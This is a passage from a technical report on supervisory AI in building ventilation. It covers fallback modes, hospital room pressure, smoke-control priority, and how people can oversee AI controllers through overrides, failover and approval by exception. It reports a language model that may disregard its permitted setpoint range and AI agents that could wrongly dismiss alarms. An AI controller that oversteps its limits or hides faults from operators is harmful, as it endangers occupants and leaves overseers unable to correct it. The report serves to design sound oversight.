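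| Manual | A person | Someone issues an override | Expiry time chosen by that person | Override ends; go to fallback |

These limits still permit a short hold. If the crowd arrives just after an AI command and the next command never comes, carbon dioxide in the room reaches about 1,050 parts per million before fallback begins. A designer who cannot accept that level needs a local carbon dioxide control loop that runs independently of the AI.

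The controller needs more evidence to return to normal mode than to leave it, because a sensor may work only intermittently. Suppose a wireless sensor drops out every 15 minutes, each time for long enough to trigger narrowed mode. If a single good reading restores normal mode, the controller makes 96 handovers a day in each direction. With the 30-minute rule, it leaves normal mode once and stays out until someone fixes the sensor or the 24 hours run out.

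Conventional systems do the same with temperatures and alarms. The Maico unit stops when supply air falls to 5 °C and restarts only at 10 °C. ASHRAE's alarm rules include a waiting period during which an alarm cannot sound again. The 2020 revision starts that period when the alarm clears rather than when the alarm begins, so a long alarm no longer uses it up.

A return condition can also be too strict. If brief dropouts occur at random, once an hour on average, the controller waits an average of about 39 minutes to complete a 30-minute run without a dropout, and more than two days to complete a four-hour one.

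The equipment must also be able to meet the condition for ending a fallback while the fallback is running. The older overnight heating rule in Guideline 36 switched heating on when zones fell below their night setpoints and kept it on until they rose above those setpoints by a margin. ASHRAE found that zones never got that warm, because the heating was also controlling to the night setpoints. The revised rule raises the heating setpoint by 2 °C while the mode is active. By default, five zones must request heating before the mode starts, and it runs for at least 10 minutes and until no requests remain.

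The same revision removed a separate freeze mode that had started overnight heating when any one zone fell below 4 °C. ASHRAE reasoned that overnight heating already prevents very cold zones. But with the default threshold of five requests, one freezing room would not start the heating by itself, so a building with a vulnerable room may need a lower threshold.

During fallback, the AI's model can predict the effect of each command from the sequence, and software can compare that prediction with the result. This tests the model's accuracy only for the sequence's commands, so its predictions could still be wrong for the different commands the AI might choose. Returning through narrowed mode limits the damage if they are.

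### Changing over smoothly

A change of mode can jolt equipment even when both controllers work correctly. The main cause is the local control loop's accumulated error. Suppose that a heating valve is 40% open under a direct AI command, and a conventional loop is about to take over. The loop's output is

valve opening = K_p · e + I,

where e is the present error, K_p is the response to it, and I is the contribution from accumulated error. Let K_p be 5% per °C and e be 2 °C. If the loop has been running in the background without controlling the valve, I may have reached 100%, and the valve will jump to fully open. If the software resets I to zero, the valve will drop to 10%. To keep the valve where it is, the software needs to set

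I = current valve opening − K_p · e = 40% − 10% = 30%.

The loop can then correct the remaining error gradually. Designers call this bumpless transfer. The loop needs the valve's actual position for this calculation, because the AI's last command may differ from it.

ASHRAE's *Addendum y to Guideline 36-2021* (2024) describes a problem in conventional air handlers with a separate damper for minimum outdoor air. When minimum outdoor air control was on, too much accumulated error in the supply-air temperature loop could cause the outdoor and return dampers to close together, leaving the supply fan little air to draw on.

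Setpoints need a similar transition. If the AI has been using a supply-air temperature of 16 °C and the sequence uses 13 °C, lowering the setpoint by 0.1 °C a minute spreads the change over half an hour. When several air handlers fall back together, this also keeps them from all going to full cooling at once.

A dangerous command should be replaced immediately rather than through a smooth transition. For example, a damper admitting freezing air should close at once. A milder risk allows a gradual takeover, as in a Systemair controller with a separate protective loop. By default, the loop takes over the heating valve and gradually opens it when the temperature it monitors for freezing falls below 12 °C. The loop returns control once the temperature is safe, but triggers an alarm if the temperature falls below 7 °C.

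### What fallback costs

The BCOOLER trials give the best field estimate of the extra energy used during a fallback. The AI saved 9% and 13%, so the sequence used about 10% and 15% more energy than the AI in comparable conditions. But those figures exclude the first two hours after each handover, so they don't cover any part of a one-hour fallback. The extra energy used by frequent short fallbacks could be higher or lower than these figures suggest.

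Time spent in fallback also lowers the overall saving. If an AI saves 9% while running, but the sequence takes over for 30% of the building's energy use, the overall saving falls to about 6%. The loss would be smaller if the AI tended to withhold action when it saves little. BCOOLER saved little in warm weather and under heavy load.

Fallback can also improve results. In CLUE's Pittsburgh simulations, a tighter gate improved comfort with little extra energy use. In the three-day industrial trial, the conventional rules kept temperatures closer to target.

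These comparisons all assume a control sequence with working sensors. If a carbon dioxide sensor fails, the extra energy use depends mainly on the rule that replaces its reading. The meeting room's full-occupancy preset would use an extra 4 kW in freezing weather with only five people present, whether or not the building had an AI.

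## Rooms where air pressure or smoke control protects people

Office workers usually complain when bad ventilation makes them uncomfortable, but people in a hospital corridor can't feel or smell air flowing out of a tuberculosis patient's room. Hospitals prevent this flow by keeping isolation rooms at a slightly lower pressure than the corridor, so that air leaks in around the door instead of out. They keep operating rooms at a slightly higher pressure so that corridor air stays away from open wounds, and do the same in protective environment rooms for patients with weakened immune systems. Most laboratories that handle hazardous materials operate below corridor pressure, and staff do the riskiest work with fumes in fume hoods, which are enclosures with their own exhaust.

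### The required pressures

In the United States, the main rules are in ASHRAE Standard 170. ASHRAE's *Proposed Addendum s to Standard 170-2021, Ventilation of Health Care Facilities* (2024) reproduces the 2021 edition's requirements for operating rooms. The pressure must exceed that of every adjoining space by at least 2.5 pascals (Pa) "at all times", and the room needs at least 20 air changes an hour, meaning an hourly air supply of 20 times the room's volume. For isolation rooms, HFM Magazine's *Planning and maintaining hospital air isolation rooms* gives a minimum of 12 air changes an hour and a pressure at least 2.5 Pa below the surroundings. A table from the CDC, the US public health agency, also gives 12 air changes.

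| Room | Pressure relative to neighbouring spaces | Minimum air changes an hour | Of which outdoor air |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating room | At least 2.5 Pa higher | 20 | 4 |
| Protective environment room | Higher | 12 | 2 |
| Airborne infection isolation room | At least 2.5 Pa lower | 12 | 2 |
| Laboratory work room, specialised outpatient facility | Lower | 6 | 2 |

The newest edition of the standard is from 2025, but authorities enforce different editions, according to ASHE (2025), the society of hospital engineers that developed the standard with ASHRAE. A hospital therefore has to ask which edition applies.

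An addendum from ASHRAE (2025) requires the pressure relationships to hold in all modes of operation, except where the standard's tables specify otherwise, so an automated system's energy-saving or fallback mode has no general exemption. Another addendum, ASHRAE (2020), requires isolation, protective environment and operating rooms to keep their ventilation and pressure when normal power fails, unless the building neither has nor needs an essential power system.

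The pressure difference determines which way air leaks, while air changes dilute contamination already in the room. If the air mixes well and the source has gone, removing 99% of the contamination takes ln(100)/n hours, where n is the number of air changes an hour. That is 23 minutes at 12 air changes an hour and 46 minutes at six. An AI that halves the airflow as soon as an infectious patient leaves for an X-ray would double the time the room takes to clear.

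### From airflow to pressure

The pressure difference comes from a mismatch between the air that fans push into a room and the air that they draw out. In an isolation room, exhaust exceeds supply, and the shortfall enters through gaps. As air speeds up through a gap, the pressure difference ΔP becomes speed v:

ΔP = ½ · ρ · v², so v = √(2ΔP/ρ),

where ρ is the density of air. The stream narrows as it passes through, so the flow is smaller than v times the gap's area A. A discharge coefficient, C_d, corrects for this:

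Q = C_d · A · √(2ΔP/ρ).

If C_d is 0.65, ρ is 1.2 kg/m³ and A is 0.02 m² (a 2 cm gap under a door one metre wide), the exhaust has to exceed the supply by about 26.5 litres a second to maintain a pressure difference of 2.5 Pa. In a 40 m³ room with 12 air changes an hour, the fans would draw out 133 litres a second and supply about 107.

The formula agrees well with one set of measurements. *Study on the migration characteristics of bioaerosols and optimization of ventilation patterns* describes an isolation ward designed to China's national standard, at 15 Pa below the reference pressure, next to a buffer room at 10 Pa below it. For that 5 Pa difference, the formula gives an average air speed of 1.9 metres a second through the gap under the door, and the measured speed was 1.8.

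Now suppose that the supply-airflow sensor reads 20 litres a second too low. The screen shows 107 litres a second, but the fan is delivering 127, and only about 6.5 litres a second enter through the gap. Rearranging the formula gives

ΔP = (ρ/2) · [Q / (C_d · A)]² ≈ 0.15 Pa.

A 16% error in one airflow sensor has removed 94% of the pressure difference. If the sensor reads more than about 26 litres a second too low, air flows out of the room.

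A new leak can cause a similar loss of pressure difference even when both airflow sensors work perfectly. If someone runs a cable through the ceiling and leaves a hole as large as the gap under the door, the same mismatch in airflow produces only a quarter of the original pressure difference, about 0.6 Pa.

### Controlling pressure directly or by offset

Direct pressure control measures the pressure difference between the room and the corridor, and a local control loop adjusts a damper to keep it on target. This corrects for new leaks and for errors in the airflow sensors, but the pressure sensor has to measure a very small difference. A target of −2.5 Pa is equivalent to the pressure of a quarter of a millimetre of water. If the sensor reads 2.5 Pa too low, the loop adds supply air until the room is at corridor pressure, while the display still shows the target. A sensor stuck at −3 Pa is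 worse, because the loop keeps adding air to correct an error that never goes away, until the damper is fully open and air flows into the corridor.

Offset control measures supply and exhaust airflow and keeps a fixed difference between them, such as 26 litres a second. It doesn't depend on a small pressure reading, but it cannot detect a new leak, and an error in an airflow sensor directly changes the room's pressure.

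The two methods also respond differently to an open door. *Influence of the Pressure Difference and Door Swing on Heavy Contaminants Migration* reports that opening a door equalises the pressure immediately. A direct pressure loop may then drive its damper to one extreme, and the pressure can overshoot when the door closes. Offset control keeps drawing the same 26 litres a second inwards, but through a 1.9 m² doorway that air moves at an average of 1.4 centimetres a second, far too slow to hold back the air that a walking person drags along.

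A sensible design combines the two. The offset provides fast control, one pressure sensor slowly adjusts the offset within fixed limits, and a second triggers the alarm. If the first pressure sensor fails, the controller keeps the last good offset. If an airflow sensor fails in an isolation room, the controller can open the exhaust and reduce the supply to a preset position, even if the room gets uncomfortable, whereas in an operating room it needs to open the supply and reduce the exhaust.

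### What open doors let through

*Assessing airborne transmission risks in COVID-19 hospitals* found evidence that air leaked through the doors of COVID-19 wards kept at negative pressure. Eight corridor air samples taken with the doors closed tested negative for the virus, while four taken during doctors' rounds and one taken during a meal delivery tested positive. A correct pressure reading with the doors closed is therefore weak evidence that the air stays contained when staff go in and out, though the samples don't show whether anyone caught the infection from leaked air.

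*Maintaining differential pressure gradients does not increase safety inside modern BSL-4 laboratories* examines laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens. It calculates that a person walking between two rooms carries 0.76 m³ of air through the doorway without a pressure difference and 0.736 m³ with one, only 3% less. Waiting five minutes before opening the door reduces the virus concentration much more, from 34 to about 14 per cubic metre, and the same formula gives about 1 after 20 minutes. The argument depends on airtight doors, which stop leakage in either direction when shut, so it does not apply to a hospital room with a gap under its door, which needs the pressure difference all day.

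### Why no single fallback position is safe

A command that protects one room can expose people in another.

| Event | Isolation room | Operating room |
|---|---|---|
| Supply stops, exhaust or return continues | Stays below corridor pressure | Falls below corridor pressure, and corridor air enters |
| Exhaust or return stops, supply continues | Rises above corridor pressure, and contaminated air leaves | Stays above corridor pressure |
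| Both stop | Loses its pressure difference | Loses its pressure difference |
| Both fall to 40% of normal | Keeps 16% of its pressure difference | Keeps 16% of its pressure difference |

Closing the outdoor-air damper and stopping the fans to prevent freezing would remove an operating room's protection, so designers have to use another method there, such as preheating the outdoor air.

An energy-saving program can easily cause the proportional reduction in the last row. Suppose an operating room has 20 air changes of supply and 16 of return, which keep it 10 Pa above the corridor. At night, the program multiplies both by 0.4, giving 8 and 6.4. The offset falls from 4 air changes to 1.6 and the pressure difference to 1.6 Pa, below the required minimum. Medical Construction & Design, a trade magazine, recommends 8 air changes of supply and 4 of return for an unoccupied operating room. This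 also saves fan energy, but the offset stays at 4, so the pressure difference does not change.

Freezing the commands can also remove protection, because airflow through a fixed damper still rises roughly with the square root of the duct pressure. Suppose the isolation room's supply damper is frozen in place while dampers elsewhere close for the night, raising the duct pressure from 150 to 250 Pa. The supply to the isolation room increases from 107 to 138 litres a second. Exhaust is still 133, so air flows out of the room into the corridor. An AI could cause this by adjusting only the offices on the same air handler.

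In some rooms, the safe direction of airflow depends on the patient. Saravia, Raynor and Streifel (2007), in *A performance assessment of airborne infection isolation rooms*, found that about 10% of 560 isolation rooms had ventilation that also let them be used as protective environment rooms, contrary to the guidelines. Software cannot choose a safe fallback for such a room from sensor readings alone, because the choice depends on whether the patient is infectious or vulnerable to infection.

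### How often the pressure is wrong

Surveys have found many failures, all under conventional control. *Evaluation of rooms with negative pressure ventilation* (Fraser, Johnson and colleagues, 1993) reports tests of 115 isolation rooms with their doors closed. Air flowed out to the corridor in 52 of them (45%).

*Identification of Factors That Disrupt Negative Air Pressurization of Respiratory Isolation Rooms* (Pavelchak, DePersis and colleagues, 2015; first published in 2000) reports on 140 rooms in 38 facilities, mostly hospitals and prisons. New York State inspectors tested the rooms with visible smoke between 1992 and 1998 and found air flowing outwards in 38% of the rooms. They linked 54% of these failures to unbalanced ventilation, 14% to anterooms shared by several rooms, 11% to turbulent air and 10% to inaccurate automatic controls.

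Of the 140 rooms, 38 had a continuous pressure monitor, and 19 of those monitors indicated airflow in the opposite direction to the smoke. Pavelchak and colleagues attribute about three-quarters of these errors to the instruments' limitations and the rest to malfunctions. In one facility, a state-of-the-art computerised system for monitoring and controlling ventilation malfunctioned in the room of a patient with infectious, drug-resistant tuberculosis. Infection control staff discovered the problem during their daily smoke test.

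New York then ordered hospitals to smoke-test every isolation room holding a potentially infectious tuberculosis patient daily, even if the room had an electronic monitor. Federal guidance called for only monthly checks of rooms with pressure sensors, according to Hospital Employee Health's *Daily testing ordered for TB isolation rooms* (1999). Margaret Oxtoby, who ran the state's tuberculosis bureau, warned that electronic readouts could be "falsely reassuring". The survey had found faulty airflow, but she said the state had found no health care workers exposed to infectious tuberculosis because of it.

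Saravia and colleagues measured pressure in 672 rooms with a gauge. Only 9% had higher pressure than their surroundings, a much lower share than in the earlier surveys, but only 32% reached the recommended 2.5 Pa. Hospitals may have improved, though Saravia and colleagues note that their better measurements and choice of hospitals could also explain the difference. Roughly three-quarters of the rooms they checked for a permanent pressure monitor had one, so having a monitor evidently did not ensure that staff corrected the pressure.

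Leakage helps explain the results. Rooms with solid ceilings averaged 4.4 Pa below their surroundings, compared with 2.0 Pa for rooms with dropped ceilings, which tend to leak around pipes and wires. The number of air changes explained only 1.5% of the variation in pressure, so an AI can infer almost nothing about a room's pressure from the fact that it gets its 12 air changes.

A daily smoke test can also miss a problem, because the pressure might reverse an hour later. Saravia and colleagues cite work by Rice and colleagues, who monitored four isolation rooms for two to three months in both summer and winter. The rooms averaged 0.3 Pa below their surroundings but varied from 1.3 Pa below to 0.7 Pa above. Hospitals need both continuous monitoring and a check that does not rely on the same sensor. That check can be very simple; under the University of Toledo's *Airborne Infection Isolation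 (negative pressure) Room Daily Air Exchange Monitoring*, nurses hold a piece of tissue about an inch above the floor outside the closed door.

There is less evidence on operating rooms. *Risk factors for surgical site infections in abdominal surgeries in Ghana* covers 358 operations. Power cuts interrupted 16 of them, and the ventilation malfunctioned in 12. The researchers linked the malfunctions to the power cuts, even though the hospital had an automatic standby generator. Restoring electricity is not enough if the fans and their controllers do not restart properly. Staff opened the doors an average of 91 times per operation. They would soon ignore a pressure alarm that sounded at every opening, so the alarm needs a short delay or a door switch.

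### What an AI could decide

Temperature control is the obvious task to give a supervisory AI, but it can affect room pressure. If the AI cools an isolation room by increasing its supply air, the room's pressure rises unless the exhaust increases by the same amount. Adjusting a heating coil in the supply duct changes the temperature without changing the airflow.

*Design and Implementation of a Cascade Control System* (2025) describes a conventional controller for operating rooms that gives pressure priority over temperature. In one test, the room's pressure was only 2.3 Pa above the corridor's, below the controller's normal range of 3 to 15 Pa. The controller stopped regulating temperature, opened the supply fully and limited the return damper to 25% until the pressure recovered. It did the same when the room's pressure fell to 4.9 Pa below the corridor's. The same response in an isolation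 room would push contaminated air out.

A reasonable division of decisions follows.

| Decision | Who or what decides | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Operating-room temperature | AI, unless the surgical team asks for something else | ASHRAE's design range of 20–24 °C |
| Airflow in an unoccupied operating room | AI may request a reduction, and local control carries it out | Fixed minimum airflow and unchanged offset |
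| Airflow in an occupied isolation room | Local control | At least 12 air changes an hour |
| Laboratory airflow | AI, within limits set by safety staff | Hazard assessment, fume-hood exhaust and room pressure |
| Pressure difference or offset | Local control loop | No AI access |
| Response to fire, power failure or fan failure | Interlocks and emergency controls | No AI access |

An AI should not reduce the airflow in an operating room based only on its own estimate that the room is empty. Medical Construction & Design suggests tying the unoccupied mode to the main light switch or a separate switch, and asking nurses where to put the switch and when the room counts as unoccupied. The AI could then lower the airflow only after staff had switched the room to that mode.

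For laboratories, ASHRAE's 2025 addendum allows fewer air changes than its table lists if a hazard assessment shows that a lower fixed rate keeps exposure acceptable, or permits a variable rate based on active sensing of contaminants or suitable proxies. Carbon dioxide and motion sensors alone would miss a chemical spill in an empty laboratory. The addendum also sets a minimum speed for hazardous exhaust leaving the building, unless an engineering analysis shows that the exhaust will be diluted enough. An AI that slows an exhaust fan could therefore keep the laboratory's pressure correct and still create a hazard near the outlet.

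Published results from AI in hospitals leave these questions open. *As AI Stresses the Grid, R-Zero Looks to Reduce HVAC Use* (Russo, 2026) describes an internal study by R-Zero, which sells occupancy-based building control. R-Zero says it installed its system across a 521,000-square-foot (48,400 m²) facility of a children's hospital system in the San Francisco Bay Area, where ventilation had run at fixed levels. The company claims the system cut heating, cooling and ventilation energy by 30%, or 23,000 kilowatt-hours, and, when few people were present, cut excess airflow by 72%.

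The two energy figures imply a baseline of about 77,000 kilowatt-hours, or 1.6 per square metre. That is far too low for a year of heating, cooling and ventilating a hospital of that size, so the figures may cover a short period or only part of the building. Russo does not say which rooms the system controlled and gives no pressure measurements. R-Zero also reports that all occupants were satisfied with the temperature, but people can be comfortable while breathing air from an isolation room.

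### When firefighters take over

In a fire, a smoke-control system uses fans and dampers to remove smoke or keep it away from escape routes. Some of this equipment may also provide everyday ventilation, so the AI and the smoke-control system can send commands to the same fan. Firefighters can switch fans on or off and open or close dampers from a separate panel.

The Massachusetts building code gives commands from the firefighters' panel the highest priority of any control point in the building, and no automatic or manual command from elsewhere may contradict them. *System Design Parameters*, an older manual on ManualsLib, ranks automatic smoke control below that panel but above ordinary operator terminals. The AI ranks below all three, so in BACnet it is given a lower priority level.

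The panel may not override every control. ManualsLib's *Firefighter Smoke Control Station* makes exceptions for controls that prevent electrical overload, protect people or prevent major damage to the system. Engineers have to agree these exceptions with the local fire authority, because the right action during a fire can differ from the right one in normal operation. For example, it may be worth losing a fan motor to keep a staircase clear for another ten minutes.

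The order and timing of fans and dampers also matter. Rimkus' *How Smoke Control Systems Protect Buildings* warns that a fan that starts before its dampers open can damage ducts and create enough pressure to trap people behind doors. A pressure difference of 100 Pa exerts 200 newtons on a 2 m² door, and a person at the handle has to overcome about half of that force. An AI that holds a damper closed at the wrong priority level could delay its opening, which is one reason to test the full sequence with the AI running.

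NFPA 92, the US fire-safety standard for smoke control, requires control systems to be listed for smoke control under category UUKL of UL 864, a product-safety standard for fire alarm controls (National Fire Protection Association, 2023). Listing means that a testing organisation has evaluated the equipment for that purpose. Johnson Controls' *Smoke Control application configuration* shows a listed building automation system that handles both smoke control and ordinary control. It also requires designers to comply with all restrictions on devices and communication, so an owner should check whether connecting an AI server affects the listing.

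Status read-back also matters for smoke control. According to ManualsLib's *VM-1 Smoke Management Application Guide*, the firefighters' panel should show the actual status of every smoke-control fan that can move at least 2,000 cubic feet of air a minute (944 litres a second), and a pressure difference should confirm that air is moving.

Regular tests are supposed to find faults before a fire. ACHR News' *Smoke control designed for failure part 3* says that the required weekly self-test is commonly missing when commissioning begins or gets disabled soon afterwards. Printouts at the firefighters' panel often show the same faulty devices week after week. This is a trade writer's experience and not a survey, but it suggests that a correct priority scheme may never have been properly tested. Adding an AI is a good time to test it. *Controls retrofits preserving smoke control*, also from ACHR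 News, calls for special tests of the fire inputs and overrides whenever a contractor replaces the building's controls.

In a hospital, firefighters may need to stop a fan that also keeps an isolation room at lower pressure than the corridor, so the fire plan has to specify where staff will move infectious patients.

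## What the human supervisor can realistically do

Air pressure in an isolation room can reverse within seconds, too fast for an operator at a screen to prevent it. A cooling plant changes more slowly, so a person may have time to check an AI's proposals before the equipment acts on them. Google tried this kind of human checking in its own data centres and later replaced it.

In 2016, Google and DeepMind built a system that recommended cooling settings, which operators vetted and applied. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, report that the operators learned from it, for example to spread the cooling load over more machines. But the operators also found that applying the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether they could get similar savings without the manual work. By August 2018, a new system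 was applying settings itself in several data centres. Every five minutes it took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted the energy use of different actions and sent the chosen action to the plant.

Only one of the new system's eight safeguards, the override, needs a person when something goes wrong. Operators can use it at any time, and it takes precedence over the AI. The other seven work automatically. Uncertainty estimation discards low-confidence actions. Two-layer verification checks the chosen action against the operators' safety limits, then against separate limits in the data centre's local control system. The cloud software and the plant stay in constant communication, and continuous monitoring checks for broken limits. If the AI breaks one, an automatic failover puts the system in a neutral state, a smooth transfer prevents sudden changes, and conventional rules serve as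 the backup.

Google also confined the AI to a narrow operating range, accepting smaller savings in return for reliability. Even so, Gamble and Gao report that the improvement in cooling efficiency grew from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later. These are the company's own figures. They compare electricity use per unit of cooling before and after AI control began, and don't measure the data centres' total electricity use. The BCOOLER trials made a stricter comparison by alternating daily between the AI and the old rules, and found smaller savings.

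Google's figures end in July 2018 and don't include how often operators took over. BCOOLER, a later system, reused the design and could act only after an operator flipped a switch.

One of the system's successes also shows why approving its actions would be hard. Dan Fuenffinger, a Google operator, was amazed that the AI had learned to save energy by using winter weather to make colder water than normal. A cautious approver might have rejected that setting because it was unfamiliar. Someone who saw only BCOOLER's 47 °F chiller setpoint could not have told whether it came from a discovery or a sensor fault.

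### The approval load

A controller that acts every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day. If each decision sets twelve values, as BCOOLER's could, a person who approves everything has to check 3,456 values. At ten seconds each, one decision takes two minutes. In general,

hours of checking per day = decisions per day × share sent to a person × minutes per decision ÷ 60,

which gives 9.6 hours a day for approving everything. Ten seconds is enough to see whether a value has changed a lot, but not to work out why.

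| Arrangement | Daily work in this example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 9.6 hours, spread across day and night | Approval becomes a habit, or the plant waits for it |
| Approve exceptions | 12 minutes if the software flags 2% of decisions, 2.9 hours if it flags 30% | A confidently wrong model flags nothing |
| Approve limits in advance | None on most days; 24 limits to review when the season or building use changes | Settings within the limits can still combine badly |
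| Monitor and intervene | No approvals, but constant attention | The person may notice too late |

A 30% handover rate is realistic for a bad day, since CLUE, the simulated office controller, handed over about that share of its steps on one January day. Exceptions also tend to cluster. A heatwave could produce one every five minutes all afternoon, when the operator is already busy, so it would be better for the controller to ask once for permission to use a wider range until evening.

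In *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows*, Cheng and Cheng (2026) propose a general software design for approval by exception. The software asks a person only when an action carries high risk, the model's confidence is low, the case is unfamiliar or a policy requires it. They suggest that if people repeatedly approve similar actions, the software might safely take those actions without asking. This is risky, because an operator who approves everything without looking leaves the same record as one who checks carefully and finds no problems. Before removing an approval step, the owner could insert a few obviously bad proposals, disconnected from the equipment, and see whether the operator rejects them. Cheng and Cheng do not test their design on people.

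The designer also has to decide what happens if nobody answers. In *Humanwashing*, a critique of vague claims about a "human in the loop", Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) distinguish systems that act unless someone stops them from systems that need an explicit instruction to act. They trace one version of the second kind, "management by consent", to Billings's 1991 work on aircraft automation. It keeps the pilot involved and so at least partly aware of what the aircraft is doing. In a building, though, waiting for consent means holding the last command, and a supervisor who answers after six minutes approves a setting that the next calculation has already replaced.

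For most buildings, the workable arrangement is for the supervisor to approve limits for routine setpoints in advance, and for the AI to ask the supervisor about rare, slow decisions, such as shutting down a chiller for the weekend. The supervisor should be able to intervene in either case, but the building's safety shouldn't depend on them doing so.

### Attention, practice and alarms

Automation complacency is the tendency to check a system less carefully after it has been right many times. Suppose the AI makes 288 decisions a day and one in every 1,000 is a serious mistake. A serious mistake then occurs about every three and a half days. If three operators share the decisions equally, each sees one about every ten days, after approving about a thousand sound decisions. Telling operators to pay more attention does little to prevent complacency when mistakes are this rare.

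Someone who has stopped following a process lacks a current picture of it when control returns to them. Endsley and Kiris wrote in 1995 about the poor performance of people "out of the loop", and Wilson and colleagues point out that this loop is mainly one of information. A building operator may have full authority to take over and still not know that a damper hasn't moved since the afternoon.

Wilson and colleagues also cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies of decision systems. On average, people and AI together performed significantly worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them reduced performance when the AI was better than the people and improved it when the AI was not. If this holds for building control, requiring routine human approval could make a good controller perform worse, because people would sometimes reject settings that were better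 than their own choices.

The finding that people and AI together perform worse on average than the better of the two alone is a limited argument against human checks. It doesn't show that people do worse with AI than without it. Owners may also care about more than average performance, and accept slightly lower savings every day to prevent one frozen coil. A person is most useful when they know something the AI doesn't, such as that a technician replaced a sensor that morning.

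Operators can also lose manual skill. If the AI handles all the ordinary days, the operator takes over mainly on difficult ones, with less practice than before and with equipment in an unfamiliar state. Drills can help, as can planned days when the building runs on its sequence of operations, which also show whether that fallback still works.

Too many alarms make it harder for operators to know when to take over. If CLUE's uncertainty measure performed as it did in the simulated Pittsburgh July, 288 predictions a day would produce about 12 alarms, fewer than one of them correct. Switching briefly to conventional rules a dozen times a day may use only a little extra energy, but an operator who has found nothing wrong eleven times is unlikely to investigate the twelfth alarm carefully. A threshold that works well for automatic fallback can therefore be far too sensitive for alerting a person.

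Much of the research on people supervising automation comes from aviation, vehicles and the military, so applying it to building operators is an inference. Researchers could test it directly by having operators supervise a simulated plant, introducing faults such as a stuck sensor, and measuring how quickly the operators respond under each arrangement.

### What a handover message must contain

A handover to a person works only if

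time to notice + time to understand + time to reach the equipment + time for the action to take effect < time left.

A good request helps the supervisor understand the problem faster. Cheng and Cheng propose that each request include the current state, the proposed action, the model's confidence and the constraints that apply. A building operator also needs a deadline, because conditions keep changing while the request is unanswered.

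For the air handler whose outdoor-air damper stayed at 75% on an autumn afternoon while the weather turned cold, a message at 18:00 could contain the following.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing data | No outdoor temperature reading since 15:00 |
| Current command | Outdoor-air damper held at 75% since 15:00 |
| Time left | On the current forecast, air at the water coils reaches 0 °C at about 23:40 |
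| Choice 1 | Move the damper to 20% now; the rooms may need the chiller this evening |
| Choice 2 | Hold until 20:00 while a technician checks the sensor |
| If nobody answers | Damper moves to 20% at 20:00 |

The message "AI control degraded" would be much worse, because the operator would have to find all of this on other screens. The current command should come from status read-back, and the choices need to work without the missing reading.

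Some situations leave no time to message the operator first. In the crowded meeting room with the failed carbon dioxide sensor, only 3.7 minutes are available, so the software should increase the airflow and then inform the operator.

The message also has to reach someone who can act on it. Cheng and Cheng recommend looking up the responsible person when the request arises, and choosing the channel by urgency, such as a text message for an urgent approval and email for one that can wait. In a building, the software therefore needs access to the night rota. It should also send the request to a second person if the first doesn't acknowledge it.

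### Language models as controllers

*Office-in-the-Loop* (Sawada, Mizuno and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which people checked every temperature setting chosen by GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, and entered it by hand. The trial ran for about six weeks in winter and covered seven heating and cooling units in a 322 m² office in Yokohama, Japan, with an average of 18.6 people present. Every two hours, the model received room temperatures, outdoor conditions, estimated power use and workers' comfort ratings, which ran from −3 for cold to +3 for hot. It answered each request ten times, and the system used the most frequent answer.

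The checkers had 35 values to consider each day, from five rounds across seven units. This was about a hundredth of the 3,456 in the five-minute example. Sawada and colleagues chose the two-hour interval because the large room warmed and cooled slowly, not to reduce the checkers' work. They entered settings by hand because the trial covered only part of a building, and they think a whole building should have automatic control.

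Compared with the office's usual fixed setting of 23 °C, electricity use fell by 48% when the model worked from text alone, and by 35% when it also received a description of a map showing temperatures and where people were. An index of discomfort based on the workers' ratings fell by about 26% in both versions. The electricity savings remained statistically significant after adjustment for outdoor temperature and the number of people present.

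These are measured results from a real office, but the baseline was easy to beat. The language model could lower setpoints and turn off individual units, and a simple rule that did the same might have achieved much of the saving. Sawada and Mizuno work for Mitsubishi Electric, which makes heating and cooling equipment. The trial had no version without human checks, so the results reflect the work of both the model and the people checking it.

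The model made mistakes that a checker could catch. In a preliminary test with invented temperatures, Sawada and colleagues asked GPT-4 how far to open the cooling valves in four rooms with a target of 22 °C. It recommended opening the valve further in a room at 19 °C than in one at 23 °C. During the trial, the text-only version could switch off a unit with people nearby if none of them had sent a comfort rating. Someone in the office would easily notice that, but an operator responsible for 50 buildings might not. The model's instructions included a permitted range, such as 18 to 26 °C, but a language model may not follow it, so a local controller should enforce the same range.

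Explanations from a language model are a weak basis for approval. Sawada and colleagues later gave one day's data to three newer models and asked each for settings and a mathematical account of the trade-off between comfort and energy. All three chose the same settings, but GPT-4o's account gave more weight to saving power, while those of o1 and Gemini 2.0 gave more weight to comfort. The accounts therefore can't all be the correct reason for the settings. In another test, asking a model to justify its answer brought its single answers close to the average of ten answers. This makes the model more consistent, but doesn't show that the temperature it chooses is a good one.

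Commercial products now let customers choose how much of the work a person does. Climate Control News' *AI platform for facility operations* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Honeywell announced Forge Cognition, a platform that combines AI agents (programs that can plan and carry out tasks) with a simulation of the facility. Customers can run it in manual, semi-autonomous or autonomous mode. Operators set the level of oversight and can override the platform at any time.

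These are product claims, and the article gives no energy, comfort or safety results. It also does not explain which actions need approval in semi-autonomous mode or what happens if nobody responds. Honeywell is running pilots at sites including Nvidia's Voyager campus, a hotel in Dubai, a shopping centre in Singapore and Vanderbilt University. Assessing oversight would require pilot results that include how many approvals operators handled, how long the approvals took and how many bad actions operators stopped.

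Forge Cognition's agents also sort and verify alarms so that operators see fewer false ones. But if an agent wrongly dismisses an alarm, the operator may never learn of the fault. A sensible precaution is to send life-safety and freeze alarms straight to people and to have someone regularly check a sample of the dismissed alarms.

### Two cooling failures

Two data-centre outages give a better idea of whether people can step in under pressure. Neither is known to have involved AI control.

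On 30 August 2023, lightning struck electrical infrastructure 18 miles from a Microsoft data centre in Sydney, part of its Australia East region. According to Microsoft's review, quoted in DatacenterDynamics' *Staffing levels are data centers at risk of unnecessary outages*, the voltage dipped at 08:41 UTC and shut down chillers for several data centres. Some restarted automatically, but 13 did not, so staff went up to the roof to restart them one by one.

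By the time they reached the last five chillers, the water in that loop was too hot, and an interlock that protects the chillers from damage prevented a restart. The five served two data halls, which had seven chillers and needed at least four running. At 11:34, almost three hours after the voltage dip, staff began remotely shutting down the servers that were still running. With less heat to remove, the water cooled, and the chillers were running again at 12:12.

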